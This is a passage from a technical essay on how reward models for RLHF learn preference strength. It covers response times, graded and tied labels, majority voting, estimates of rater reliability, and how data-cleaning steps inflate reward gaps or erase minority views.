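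The researchers then add the assumption that larger differences between impressions produce faster choices. In the example, the rater's picks of B would be quick, because B leads by 5 points whenever she picks it. Slow picks of B would rule out this explanation. If $p$ is the chance of picking A, and $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ are the shares of her A picks and B picks that take no longer than $t$, then A is at least as good as B if:

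$$F_B(t) \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

In other words, the rater must have picked A at least as often as B within any time limit the analyst sets. The conclusion holds whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

If noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two gaps is larger. Suppose a rater picks C over A 80 percent of the time. She sees C trailing the other 20 percent of the time and, by symmetry, sees C leading by more than twice the true gap equally often. Those leads produce the fastest quarter of her picks of C, so the slowest time in that quarter corresponds to a lead of exactly twice the true gap. If the equivalent time for C against B is shorter, the gap between C and B is larger. This works even if one pair is noisier than the other, which can make choice rates misleading.

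If the noise has the same shape for every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can also predict an exact choice rate for A against B from the choices and response times for the other two pairs. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models can do this only by assuming a particular noise curve.

These results need many judgments of each pair, because they use the whole distribution of response times. They also require the link between preference strength and speed to be the same in every pair, but two long answers take longer to read than two short ones, whatever the rater thinks of them. A rater may also reject a misspelt word as quickly as a fatal drug dose, so response times, like choice rates, can fail to show how much a difference matters.

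### Learning from response times

Rearranging the drift-diffusion formulas gives a simple way to estimate a gap:

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{2p-1}{\text{mean time}}$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this equation to help an algorithm find a person's favourite option in a limited time. They give the example of an online shop whose users skip almost every product. The choices are nearly all the same, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one. They fitted the model to participants' choices and response times from three existing datasets, then simulated the algorithm 300 times for each problem. The algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices.

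They also had the algorithm concentrate on close pairs, where choices alone are most informative. This did worse than spreading the questions more evenly. The algorithm didn't know in advance which pairs were close, and people took longer to answer questions about them, which used up the available time.

This method averages several answers to the same question, but most pairs in reward modelling get only one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train one model to predict the mean time for each pair and another to make a first estimate of the reward gap. With the boundary at 1, they then choose the final gap $r$ to minimise this quantity, averaged over the comparisons:

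$$\left(Y - (T - t)\,r_0 - r\,t\right)^2$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the rater picked the first answer and −1 otherwise, $T$ is her actual time, $t$ is the predicted time and $r_0$ is the first estimate of the gap. Because of the term with $T - t$, small errors in $t$ and $r_0$ have little effect. For rewards that depend linearly on an item's features, the researchers prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

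Their method also outperformed learning from choices alone on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of roughly 500,000 examples for judging computer-generated images. But they took the true rewards from an existing reward model and simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. The test therefore shows how much accurate response times would help, but not whether real raters provide them.

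Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used real response times from 100 people, who had each made about 141 choices between some money immediately and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. Including response times reduced the share of wrong predictions from 7.54 to 6.27 percent, or about one extra correct prediction for every two people. The improvement is modest, and these choices were much simpler than comparing two chatbot answers, since each option was just an amount and a delay.

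### Times from people who disagree

Response times may be more valuable when raters have different preferences. A minority with strong preferences casts the same votes as one with weak preferences, but under the drift-diffusion model it answers faster.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this is enough to recover the average, even if each person answers only one question anonymously. Their method gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time, then averages the results. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.1 units of time counts about nine times as much as one made after 0.5. In simulations and on data from the same money experiment, the method did about as well as one that was given the boundary. Estimates based only on choices stopped improving before they reached the true average,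 however much data the researchers added.

The main proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If one group answers quickly out of haste, the method will overestimate the strength of its members' preferences. Careless raters are a particular problem because they click without reading, and quick answers count most. Their random clicks would favour A and B equally, but they would make the average less precise and could distort the estimate of the boundary, which depends heavily on the fastest answers.

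*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a related result for a reward model that must adapt to a new type of person from a few examples. Choices alone are not always enough for the model to adapt, but choices combined with response times are enough if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank not to need an exact formula for response times. Raters read at different speeds, so ten seconds may be quick for one person and slow for another. ResponseRank compares times only within a group, such as one rater's judgments, and uses only their order. It can use other signals of preference strength in the same way.

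Suppose a rater picked a winner in two comparisons and answered the first more quickly. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the reward gaps that a model predicts between winner and loser. Training tries to make this probability as large as possible:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The first factor is higher when the model gives the quicker comparison the larger gap. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the slower comparison. If the gap is 2 for the quicker comparison and 1 for the slower one, the product is 49 percent. Reversing the gaps lowers it to 22 percent, although Bradley-Terry alone would score both cases equally. When a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank is the same as Bradley-Terry.

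Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet which implies that, under reasonable conditions, a full ranking of the differences in utility between options fixes a utility scale except for its zero point and unit. Debreu relied on the same kind of ranking, but obtained it from choice rates. Because the unit is not fixed, separation can still occur in training. If a model already ranks every comparison correctly, multiplying all its utility differences by ten further raises the probability it gives the recorded choices.

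The researchers first tested ResponseRank on artificial items with known utilities. They simulated choices and response times in three ways, including the drift-diffusion model, and gave each group of judgments a different speed. ResponseRank predicted choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry with only 61 to 83 percent of the data. Its predicted utility gaps between items also correlated more strongly with the true gaps.

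Shuffling the response times made the results much worse, so the improvement came from the times. A method that assumed an exact formula linking times to gaps did worse than Bradley-Terry because it ignored differences in speed. Putting all the judgments in one group removed most of ResponseRank's advantage.

### The MultiPref test

The result was different on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 crowdworkers on 5,323 prompts. They used three signals of preference strength and averaged the results over 30 runs.

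Agreement among the four raters worked best. It raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Asking each rater whether her preference was clear or slight raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did poorly, even though the researchers compared times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length.

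They suggest that the times failed because MultiPref raters, besides choosing an answer, also rated each answer's helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. The time spent writing an explanation could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in deciding. If so, times might work better in a simpler task, but the researchers haven't shown that they do. Li and colleagues had already warned that crowdworkers' attention varies, which would be a problem even in a simpler task.

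Stated strength had other problems. Raters could label a preference only "clear" or "slight", so a ranking needed one judgment of each kind from the same person. People may also disagree about what counts as a clear preference. Comparing only labels from the same rater helps with this, but not if that rater uses the words inconsistently.

Unlike hesitation, agreement among four raters uses inconsistency itself to measure preference strength, but only roughly. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer, a random group of four will be unanimous about a quarter of the time. Measuring agreement also costs far more than timing responses. The comparison used the same pairs for each method, so it doesn't show whether a company with a fixed budget should buy four judgments of each pair or one judgment each of four times as many pairs.

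Some of the improvement on MultiPref's own test questions came from the training method, since even random rankings beat the main Bradley-Terry baseline there. Random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point gain there is better evidence that agreement carries information.

### Ties and graded answers

A rater who can answer "about the same" can give information about how strong her preferences are without contradicting herself. Suppose she calls a tie whenever the gap between two options is less than 1 point. If she ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, the gap between A and C must be at least 1 point and less than 2. Her threshold then serves as a unit, much as Fechner's just noticeable difference did, provided she uses the same threshold for every pair.

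Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat graded answers as probabilities instead. They give a win for A the value 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. If $Z$ is this value and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, training minimises:

$$-Z \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - Z)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

For one pair on its own, a tie gives a gap of zero and "slightly better" gives a gap of 1.1, so a single graded answer can produce a finite gap. A plain "better" still pushes the gap towards infinity.

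The method assumes that the average of these values across raters equals the share who prefer A. For example, if 80 percent of people would pick A when forced to choose, 60 percent might say "better" and 40 percent "about the same", which also averages 0.8. The graded answers vary less than forced choices with the same average, so the reward model has less noise to fit.

Raters may not use the words this way. Nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelt answer, but if they all call it only slightly better, its average value will be about 0.75 rather than close to 1. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of people would prefer the answer. The numbers would then fit the method, but raters would have to predict other people's preferences. For the spelling mistake, the rater's ordinary use of "slightly" may be a better guide to how much the difference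 matters.

Other methods treat graded answers as measures of preference strength. Khorasani and colleagues require a larger reward gap when the stated preference is stronger, and each step up the scale adds the same amount. The engineer chooses these equal steps, and "much better" need not mean a preference twice as strong as "better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids fixed steps by using judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. The reward gap for the weaker preference then sets the required gap for the stronger one.

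Liu and colleagues tested their method by using a large reward model to generate labels with different amounts of detail, then training two smaller models on them. The table shows how often each smaller model chose the right answer on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, same or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
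| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding ties produced most of the improvement. But the researchers generated the labels to be correct on average, and human raters' labels may not be.

In a second experiment, they kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Making a quarter of the comparisons ties barely changed Llama's accuracy on RewardBench and raised Gemma's from 83.2 to 84.9 percent. The effect on predicted probabilities was much larger. The researchers measured these with a loss, where lower is better and a model that gives every pair even odds scores 0.69. Without ties, Gemma correctly ranked 94 percent of held-out pairs from the original dataset but had a loss of 6.48. A loss that high means many of its reward gaps were far too large. With a quarter ties, the loss fell to 0.60.

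## What is lost when several labels are replaced by a majority vote?

Published datasets often include only the winning answer, even when several people judged the same item. ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train and test image-recognition systems, has one label per picture, although its creators collected several judgments for each. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) report in *How many labelers do you have?* that the creators no longer have the individual judgments. Majority voting is popular because, if raters make independent mistakes and are usually right, the majority is right more often than any one of them. But it also changes the size of the gaps that an engineer estimates from the labels.

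### Five votes in one label

Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that each rater picks the better answer with probability $p$ = 73.1 percent. If five raters vote independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or which four raters are right, and the result is 87.6 percent. An engineer who trains a reward model on majority labels treats each label as one person's judgment. Across many pairs with this gap, the better answer is labeled the winner 87.6 percent of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that rate into a gap of 1.95.

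| True gap | One rater is right | Majority of five is right | Gap estimated from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 72.1% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 87.6% | 1.95 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.6% | 4.25 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.994% | 9.8 |

The order is unchanged, but every gap is too large. Dividing by a constant doesn't correct them all, because the smallest gap in the table grew by a factor of 1.9 and the largest by a factor of 2.4. For the two medical answers that raters split 97 to 3, the estimated gap rises from 3.5 to 8.3. With $\beta$ at 1, RLHF would multiply the odds of the better answer by about 3,900 instead of 32. For the two poems, that factor rises only from 1.5 to 2.2.

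These figures assume that the reward model has to fit many similar pairs at once. If it can memorise each pair, the problem is worse, because nothing limits the gaps.

An engineer who knows that exactly five people voted, independently and with Bradley-Terry noise, can work backwards from 87.6 to 73.1 percent. Datasets don't always include that information. Cheng and his co-authors prove that majority labels alone can't determine the sizes of the gaps, because a different number of raters with a different noise curve can produce the same labels. A rate of 87.6 percent could mean five raters and a gap of 1, or one rater and a gap of 1.95.

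Even an engineer who knows all this needs far more votes if she has kept only the majority labels. To measure a gap of 2 with a typical error of 10 percent, she needs about 240 individual votes or about 290 majority labels, which require more than 1,400 votes at five votes per label. A majority label from five people is therefore less informative about the size of this gap than one person's vote, because the worse answer so rarely wins the majority.

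### Using all the labels or only the winners

Cheng and colleagues worked out what happens as the number of raters grows. In their model, each item has a list of features $x$, and each of $m$ raters independently gives it a positive label with this probability:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and $\theta \cdot x$ is the weighted total. If $x$ lists the differences between two answers in features such as accuracy and length, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with $\theta \cdot x$ as the utility gap. The direction of $\theta$, meaning the relative sizes of the weights, determines the winner of each pair. The length of $\theta$ determines how large the gaps are, so doubling every weight doubles every gap and changes no winners.

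The table compares two ways of estimating $\theta$ when the features follow a normal distribution. One fits the formula to every rater's label, and the other fits it to one majority label per item.

| | All labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of $\theta$, if the noise curve is right | Correct | Too large, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Variance of the direction, if the noise curve is right | Falls as $1/m$ | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
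| Length of $\theta$, if the noise curve is wrong | Off by a factor that doesn't grow with $m$ | Too large, by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Variance of the direction, if the noise curve is wrong | Stops falling | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ |

Suppose a company with the right noise curve goes from 25 raters per item to 100. The variance of its estimated direction falls to a quarter if it uses all the labels, but only to half if it uses majority labels. With majority labels, the estimated gaps also double, although nobody's preferences have changed.

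The square root comes from the share of items whose majority label is uncertain. Only these items help to locate the boundary between the two answers. When 60 percent of people would pick an answer, a single vote is quite uncertain, but a majority of 100 raters picks that answer 98 percent of the time. With $m$ raters, the majority is uncertain only for items within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of an even split, so most items add almost no information about the boundary.

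How much is lost depends on the items. If raters are about equally likely to choose either label for most items, majority labels are nearly as good as the full set of labels for estimating the direction. If such items are rare enough, adding raters makes the estimate from majority labels worse, because the labels become almost perfectly consistent and the data become nearly separable.

### When majority voting is the safer choice

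The bottom half of the table is an argument for majority voting. Suppose raters click at random one time in ten, so that they are right at most 95 percent of the time, even on obvious pairs. An engineer who doesn't know this fits the usual curve to all their labels. For an obvious pair, the curve might predict that raters are right 99 percent of the time, when they are right only 95 percent of the time. Each mismatch moves the weights slightly away from their correct values, in a direction that depends on the pair's features. These errors tend to cancel over many pairs, but hiring more raters per pair doesn't shrink them, because the raters will still be right only 95 percent of the time.

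A majority of five such raters is right about 99.9 percent of the time on the obvious pairs, so the mismatch there nearly disappears. The close pairs remain uncertain, but fewer pairs count as close as more raters vote. Majority voting works here because it requires only that the noise curve make the better answer more likely to win. It helps only with picking winners, since the gaps are still inflated.

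Cheng and colleagues also show how to get both advantages. If an engineer first estimates the raters' true noise curves accurately and then uses them to fit all the labels, the variance again falls as $1/m$.

All these results assume that every rater uses the same weights $\theta$ and that only their noise differs. They don't cover raters who want different things, such as the sixty people who love a poem and the forty who hate it.

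The researchers tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Each photograph had 39 labels. They fitted both methods to labels from 1 to 35 raters and repeated the experiment 100 times. Both methods classified the birds better with more raters, but using all the labels gave fewer errors than using the majority vote and came closer to how the raters actually split between the two species. The researchers counted errors against the raters' own labels, so the experiment tested how well the methods predicted people's labels more than how well they identified birds.

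In a second experiment they used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Raters were unanimous on more than 80 percent of the pictures, and the two methods did about equally well on the full dataset. They then kept only the 441 pictures on which at most 90 percent of raters agreed. On these pictures, extra raters helped the majority-label method less than the method that used every label. So keeping individual votes may help little on a dataset of mostly easy pictures, unless performance on the hard ones matters.

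### Underconfident votes and overconfident models

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, seem at first to contradict this. They studied 39 datasets in which people had labelled items with known answers, and treated the winning label's share of the vote as the probability that the label was correct. To measure calibration, they grouped items by this probability and compared it with how often the winning label was correct. The two differed by an average of 12 percentage points, and majority voting was generally underconfident, meaning that the winning label was correct more often than its vote share implied.

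The five raters with a gap of 1 show why. Each vote is worth 1 unit of log-odds, so a 3–2 result leaves a net lead of 1 and a 4–1 result a lead of 3. If neither answer was more likely to be better beforehand, the chances are:

| Vote | Winner's share | Chance that the winner is the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 60% | 73% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5–0 | 100% | 99% |

On average, the winning label gets 76 percent of the votes but is right 88 percent of the time. More raters widen this gap. If a thousand independent raters are each right 70 percent of the time, the winning label's share will be close to 70 percent, but the label will almost certainly be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, as the number of raters grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the average rater is almost never wrong.

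Whether a model trained on the majority labels is overconfident depends on what its probabilities are used to predict. In the example, the model learns to assign the better answer a probability of 87.6 percent. That is accurate for the majority vote of a panel of five, but too high for one person, who chooses the better answer 73.1 percent of the time. The vote share, averaged over many such pairs, is accurate for one person but too low for the panel. Bradley-Terry gaps are based on one person's choice rate, so for RLHF the majority-trained model is overconfident.

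Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared a language model trained on majority labels with one trained on the full split of the raters. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had judged each pair, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The probabilities from the model trained on majority labels were off by 3.6 points when compared with the majority labels and by 9.0 points when compared with the full split. The model trained on the full split was off by 9.8 and 3.1 points, respectively. A developer who checks calibration only against majority labels would therefore pick the model that misrepresents the raters.

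Label smoothing is a cheaper remedy for overconfidence. The engineer mixes a little of every answer into each label, so "implies" might become 80 percent "implies" and 10 percent each of the others. This made the model less confident about everything but didn't help it identify which sentences people disagreed about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 with the full split of the raters' labels.

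Far fewer than 100 raters per item can provide most of this benefit. With three raters' votes per item, Kohli obtained 81 percent of the improvement in matching the raters' splits and 51 percent of the improvement in identifying which items divide people. With twenty raters, the figures were 94 and 89 percent.

### Hateful or merely offensive?

HateXplain is a dataset of about 20,000 online posts that three raters each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the raters disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In 42.6 percent of the 950 disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

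These splits seem to come from raters noticing the same thing but setting different thresholds for the labels, rather than from carelessness. The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58 percent of the cases where two raters chose different labels for one of these posts, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text. One learned from majority labels and another from the split of the votes. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and its answer was the average of these outputs.

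| Measure | Majority labels | Vote splits | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisputed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful/offensive posts | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The version of the model trained on majority labels was the most confident in its mistakes, so a moderation system that sends uncertain posts to a human reviewer would send fewer of the posts it got wrong. But keeping the votes did not make the model more accurate, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training methods can't repair the labels. They would rather change how raters are asked, for example by replacing the categories with a scale of harm.

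The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, and on a 2–1 split a third of the raters rejected that label, so no model could be expected to score well. Keeping the separate votes doesn't change which label wins, so it mainly changes how confident the model should be. The confidence figures are also limited because they cover only mistakes, and the version with separate raters may have been less confident about everything.

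### Estimating each rater's reliability

Individual votes can also show which raters to trust, even if nobody knows the right answers. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which developed it for medical records, where clinicians may record different things about the same patient.

In Dawid and Skene's model, each patient has one true category and each clinician has a table of error rates, such as the chance of recording "mild" when the truth is "severe". The model assumes that clinicians err independently once the true category is fixed. The fitting procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", starts with a guess at the true categories, usually the majority vote, and estimates each clinician's error rates by comparing her answers with the guess. It then revises the guess, giving more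 weight to the clinicians who appear more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

It works because the rates at which raters agree with each other depend on how accurate they are. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) uses these pairwise patterns directly. In the simplest case, three raters answer yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no. If $a_1$ is the first rater's accuracy and $g_{12}$ is how often the first and second raters agree, then:

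$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12} - 1)(2g_{13} - 1)}{2g_{23} - 1}$$

Suppose the first two raters agree on 74 percent of questions, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. The right side is 0.64, so if the first rater does better than chance, her accuracy is 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the others. When the two weaker raters outvote her, their answer has two-thirds of the vote but only a 51 percent chance of being right. These agreement rates can't be calculated from a dataset that has only majority labels or anonymous vote counts. If the raters never disagreed, every agreement rate would be 100 percent and the formula would give all three an accuracy of 100 percent, even if they shared a misconception.

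Dawid and Skene tried their method on five anaesthetists who had graded 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) reanalysed the data in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* and estimated that the first anaesthetist, who had graded everyone three times, gave patients in the first category the right grade 86 percent of the time and the next grade 10 percent. The true category was almost certain for most patients, but a few remained in doubt. The least certain patient had a 61 percent chance of belonging to the second category and a 39 percent chance of belonging to the first.

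In the 39 datasets that Singer and colleagues studied, the Dawid-Skene probabilities were usually too high. They were off by 13.6 percentage points on average, slightly more than the raw vote shares. The researchers prove that the correct calculation would be perfectly calibrated if its assumptions held and the error rates were known, but in practice the method must estimate those rates, often from a few answers per rater. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of ten or more labels per item, the error fell to 5.4 points, so scarce data probably explain much of the overconfidence. Raters who misread the same instruction would add to it, because the method counts their shared mistake as several independent pieces of evidence.

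The assumption of one true answer causes more trouble when people disagree about values or taste. Suppose the sixty people who love the first poem and the forty who hate it judge many more poems in the same style, and split the same way each time. The Dawid-Skene method would treat the sixty as accurate and the forty as reliably wrong, so it would count each of the forty's votes against a poem as evidence in the poem's favour.

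## Which steps in RLHF remove inconsistency, and with what effect?

Majority votes and the Dawid-Skene method need several raters per item, but in most RLHF data only one rater judges each pair. A reward model can still learn the size of a preference from such data, because raters who judge similar pairs sometimes disagree. Several common steps in preparing the data remove these disagreements.

### Learning sizes from single labels

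Suppose a company collects 100 requests for recipes. For each request, one rater compares a long answer with a short one, and 73 of the raters pick the long answer. No single pair shows how strong the preference is. But if all the pairs look alike to the reward model, it has to assign about the same reward gap between the long and short answers in each. A very large gap would fit the 73 labels well and the other 27 very badly. The best fit is a gap of 1, which predicts that the long answer wins 73 percent of the time. The 27 conflicting labels limit the gap, just as conflicting judgments of a single pair would.

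Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) give this idea a theoretical basis in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their earlier paper. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ responses takes at least about $N \log N$ comparisons, but reward-model data often contain only $N/2$. They assume instead that the reward depends smoothly on a list of numbers summarising the text. They prove that, under this and other conditions, a neural network can learn the true choice rates as the data grow. As with repeated judgments of one pair, gaps in reward are harder to learn when raters are nearly unanimous.

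Generalising from similar pairs fails if the network can tell the 100 pairs apart and memorises each label. It then learns a huge advantage for the long answer in 73 pairs and for the short answer in 27. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, the best-fitting reward puts it infinitely far above the first. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao think that rarely compared responses like this explain why reward models often get worse on new data after more than one pass through the training set. To prevent this, they gradually replace the labels with the model's own predictions, so that a single comparison has little effect.

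Cleaning the labels can inflate the gaps too. If the company deletes 20 of the 27 labels that favour the short answer, the long answer wins 73 of the remaining 80 comparisons and the gap rises from 1 to 2.3. Reversing those 20 labels instead gives the long answer 93 wins out of 100 and a gap of 2.6. Deleting all 27 leaves the gap with no upper limit. The long answer stays ahead in every case, so an engineer who checks only which answer the model prefers won't notice the change.

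### What each step removes

The table shows what developers can lose, besides errors, when they make ratings more consistent.

| Step | Errors removed | Information about strength lost | Minority views lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed guidelines and training | Misunderstood instructions | Some, if raters learn to give a standard answer | Views that conflict with the guidelines |
| Dropping raters with low agreement | Careless ratings | Some, because the remaining raters waver less | Views of consistent dissenters |
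| Dropping close or disputed pairs | Some mistaken labels | Evidence that two answers are close | Both sides of the dispute |
| Merging grades | Few | The difference between strong and weak preferences | Few, unless whole grades are dropped |
| Relabelling | Labels that really are wrong | Conflicts that hold the gaps down | Choices that the relabelling model considers wrong |
| Using one AI verdict | Human lapses of attention | How nearly people were split | Any view the AI judge doesn't choose |

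Guidelines help most when raters disagree about what they should judge. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Better guidelines can specify which meaning the developer intends.

But guidelines can also replace the raters' judgment with the developer's. Coyne describes a 2019 project whose researchers gave raters instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. Raters trained this way may agree more because they have learned to predict what the researchers would say. This agreement is useful if the researchers want raters to apply the researchers' own standard, but not if they want to know what the public thinks.

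The choice of raters raises the same problem. According to Coyne, OpenAI used a soft cut-off for InstructGPT that rejected raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. A rule like this excludes people who click at random, but it also excludes careful people with different values, and it may even exclude people who share the researchers' preferences. Two people with identical preferences and ordinary Bradley-Terry noise agree only 61 percent of the time on pairs with a gap of 1. The raters who pass will tend to be less noisy than most people, which makes the estimated gaps larger.

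### Dropping disputed pairs and merging grades

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) describes several of these steps in one dataset. Three to five raters judged most pairs on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers left out zero to discourage raters from avoiding a choice. Raters could say that neither response was valid, but not that two valid responses were equally good.

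For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar ratings and averaged them. If four raters gave −3, 2, 2 and 3, this rule would drop the −3 and record a 2, leaving no sign that someone strongly preferred the other response. The researchers then removed the 10 percent of pairs whose three remaining ratings were more than two points apart. They also removed the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero, which they considered too uncertain to train on.

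These steps raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. Wang and his co-authors take the final figure as a sign of reliable data, but keeping the most similar ratings and discarding the disputed pairs raises agreement whether the discarded ratings were mistakes or honest differences. It also leaves the reward model with fewer close pairs from which it could learn to predict small gaps.

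The researchers did keep the strength of each remaining preference. A reward model that gave "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better" scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 percent for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Weighting can give a minority with strong preferences more influence. If 73 raters call the long recipe slightly better and 27 call the short one much better, the short one wins by 81 points to 73 under these weights.

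Meta discarded more of this information when it trained Llama 3. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's raters used four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta then treated the top two grades as the same, which removed information about how strongly raters preferred a response without correcting any errors. It also dropped every pair with one of the lower two grades, which were the pairs raters considered close.

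Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of replacing several ratings with one winner by training reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or every rater's label. On pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, a model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer a 79 percent chance of winning on average, compared with 67 percent for one trained on every rater's label. These chances correspond to reward gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7, so majority labels inflated the gaps, as expected from the theory of majority voting.

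### Removing labels or reversing them

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranks pairs by how strongly reward models favour the response recorded as better. It finds that the bottom 20 percent of pairs make a reward model perform worse on test data, and that reversing their labels improves the model's performance.

Many of the bottom pairs may well be mistakes, but the recipe example shows that this method can also reverse honest answers. A reward model that has learned the overall pattern scores the long answer higher by 1 in every pair, so all 27 labels for the short answer rank at the bottom. Reversing the lowest fifth turns a 73 to 27 split into 93 to 7, even if every rater answered carefully. The reward model's confidence then rises because the labels have been changed to match its scores.

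Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most successful method removed a pair when a majority of six existing reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave a chatbot trained with DPO on each dataset.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed |
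|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels hurt on three. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither response to these prompts was much good, so reversing the label couldn't help. They also found that some of the reversed labels had originally been correct.

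The benefit was less reliable with other chatbots. On HelpSteer2, removing disputed pairs lowered the scores of three of the four tested. HelpSteer2 already excluded pairs with high disagreement, which may have left less to gain from removing more.

These results favor data cleaning, but they don't show that the removed labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known right answers, they can't count how many good labels a method discards. They also scored the chatbots with a reward model, which may favor the same responses as the six reward models used for cleaning. The chatbots' scores could therefore rise even if cleaning removed the labels of raters with unusual preferences.

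### One error rate or a rate for each pair

Engineers can also leave the labels in place and trust them less. Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If $g$ is the predicted gap in favour of the recorded winner and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, training minimises:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(g) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-g)$$

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes the DPO version, conservative DPO (cDPO), as training towards a predicted probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 10 percent, the gap for a memorised pair stops growing at 2.2. This keeps the gap finite, but the limit is the same for every pair, so the limit contains no information about preference strength.

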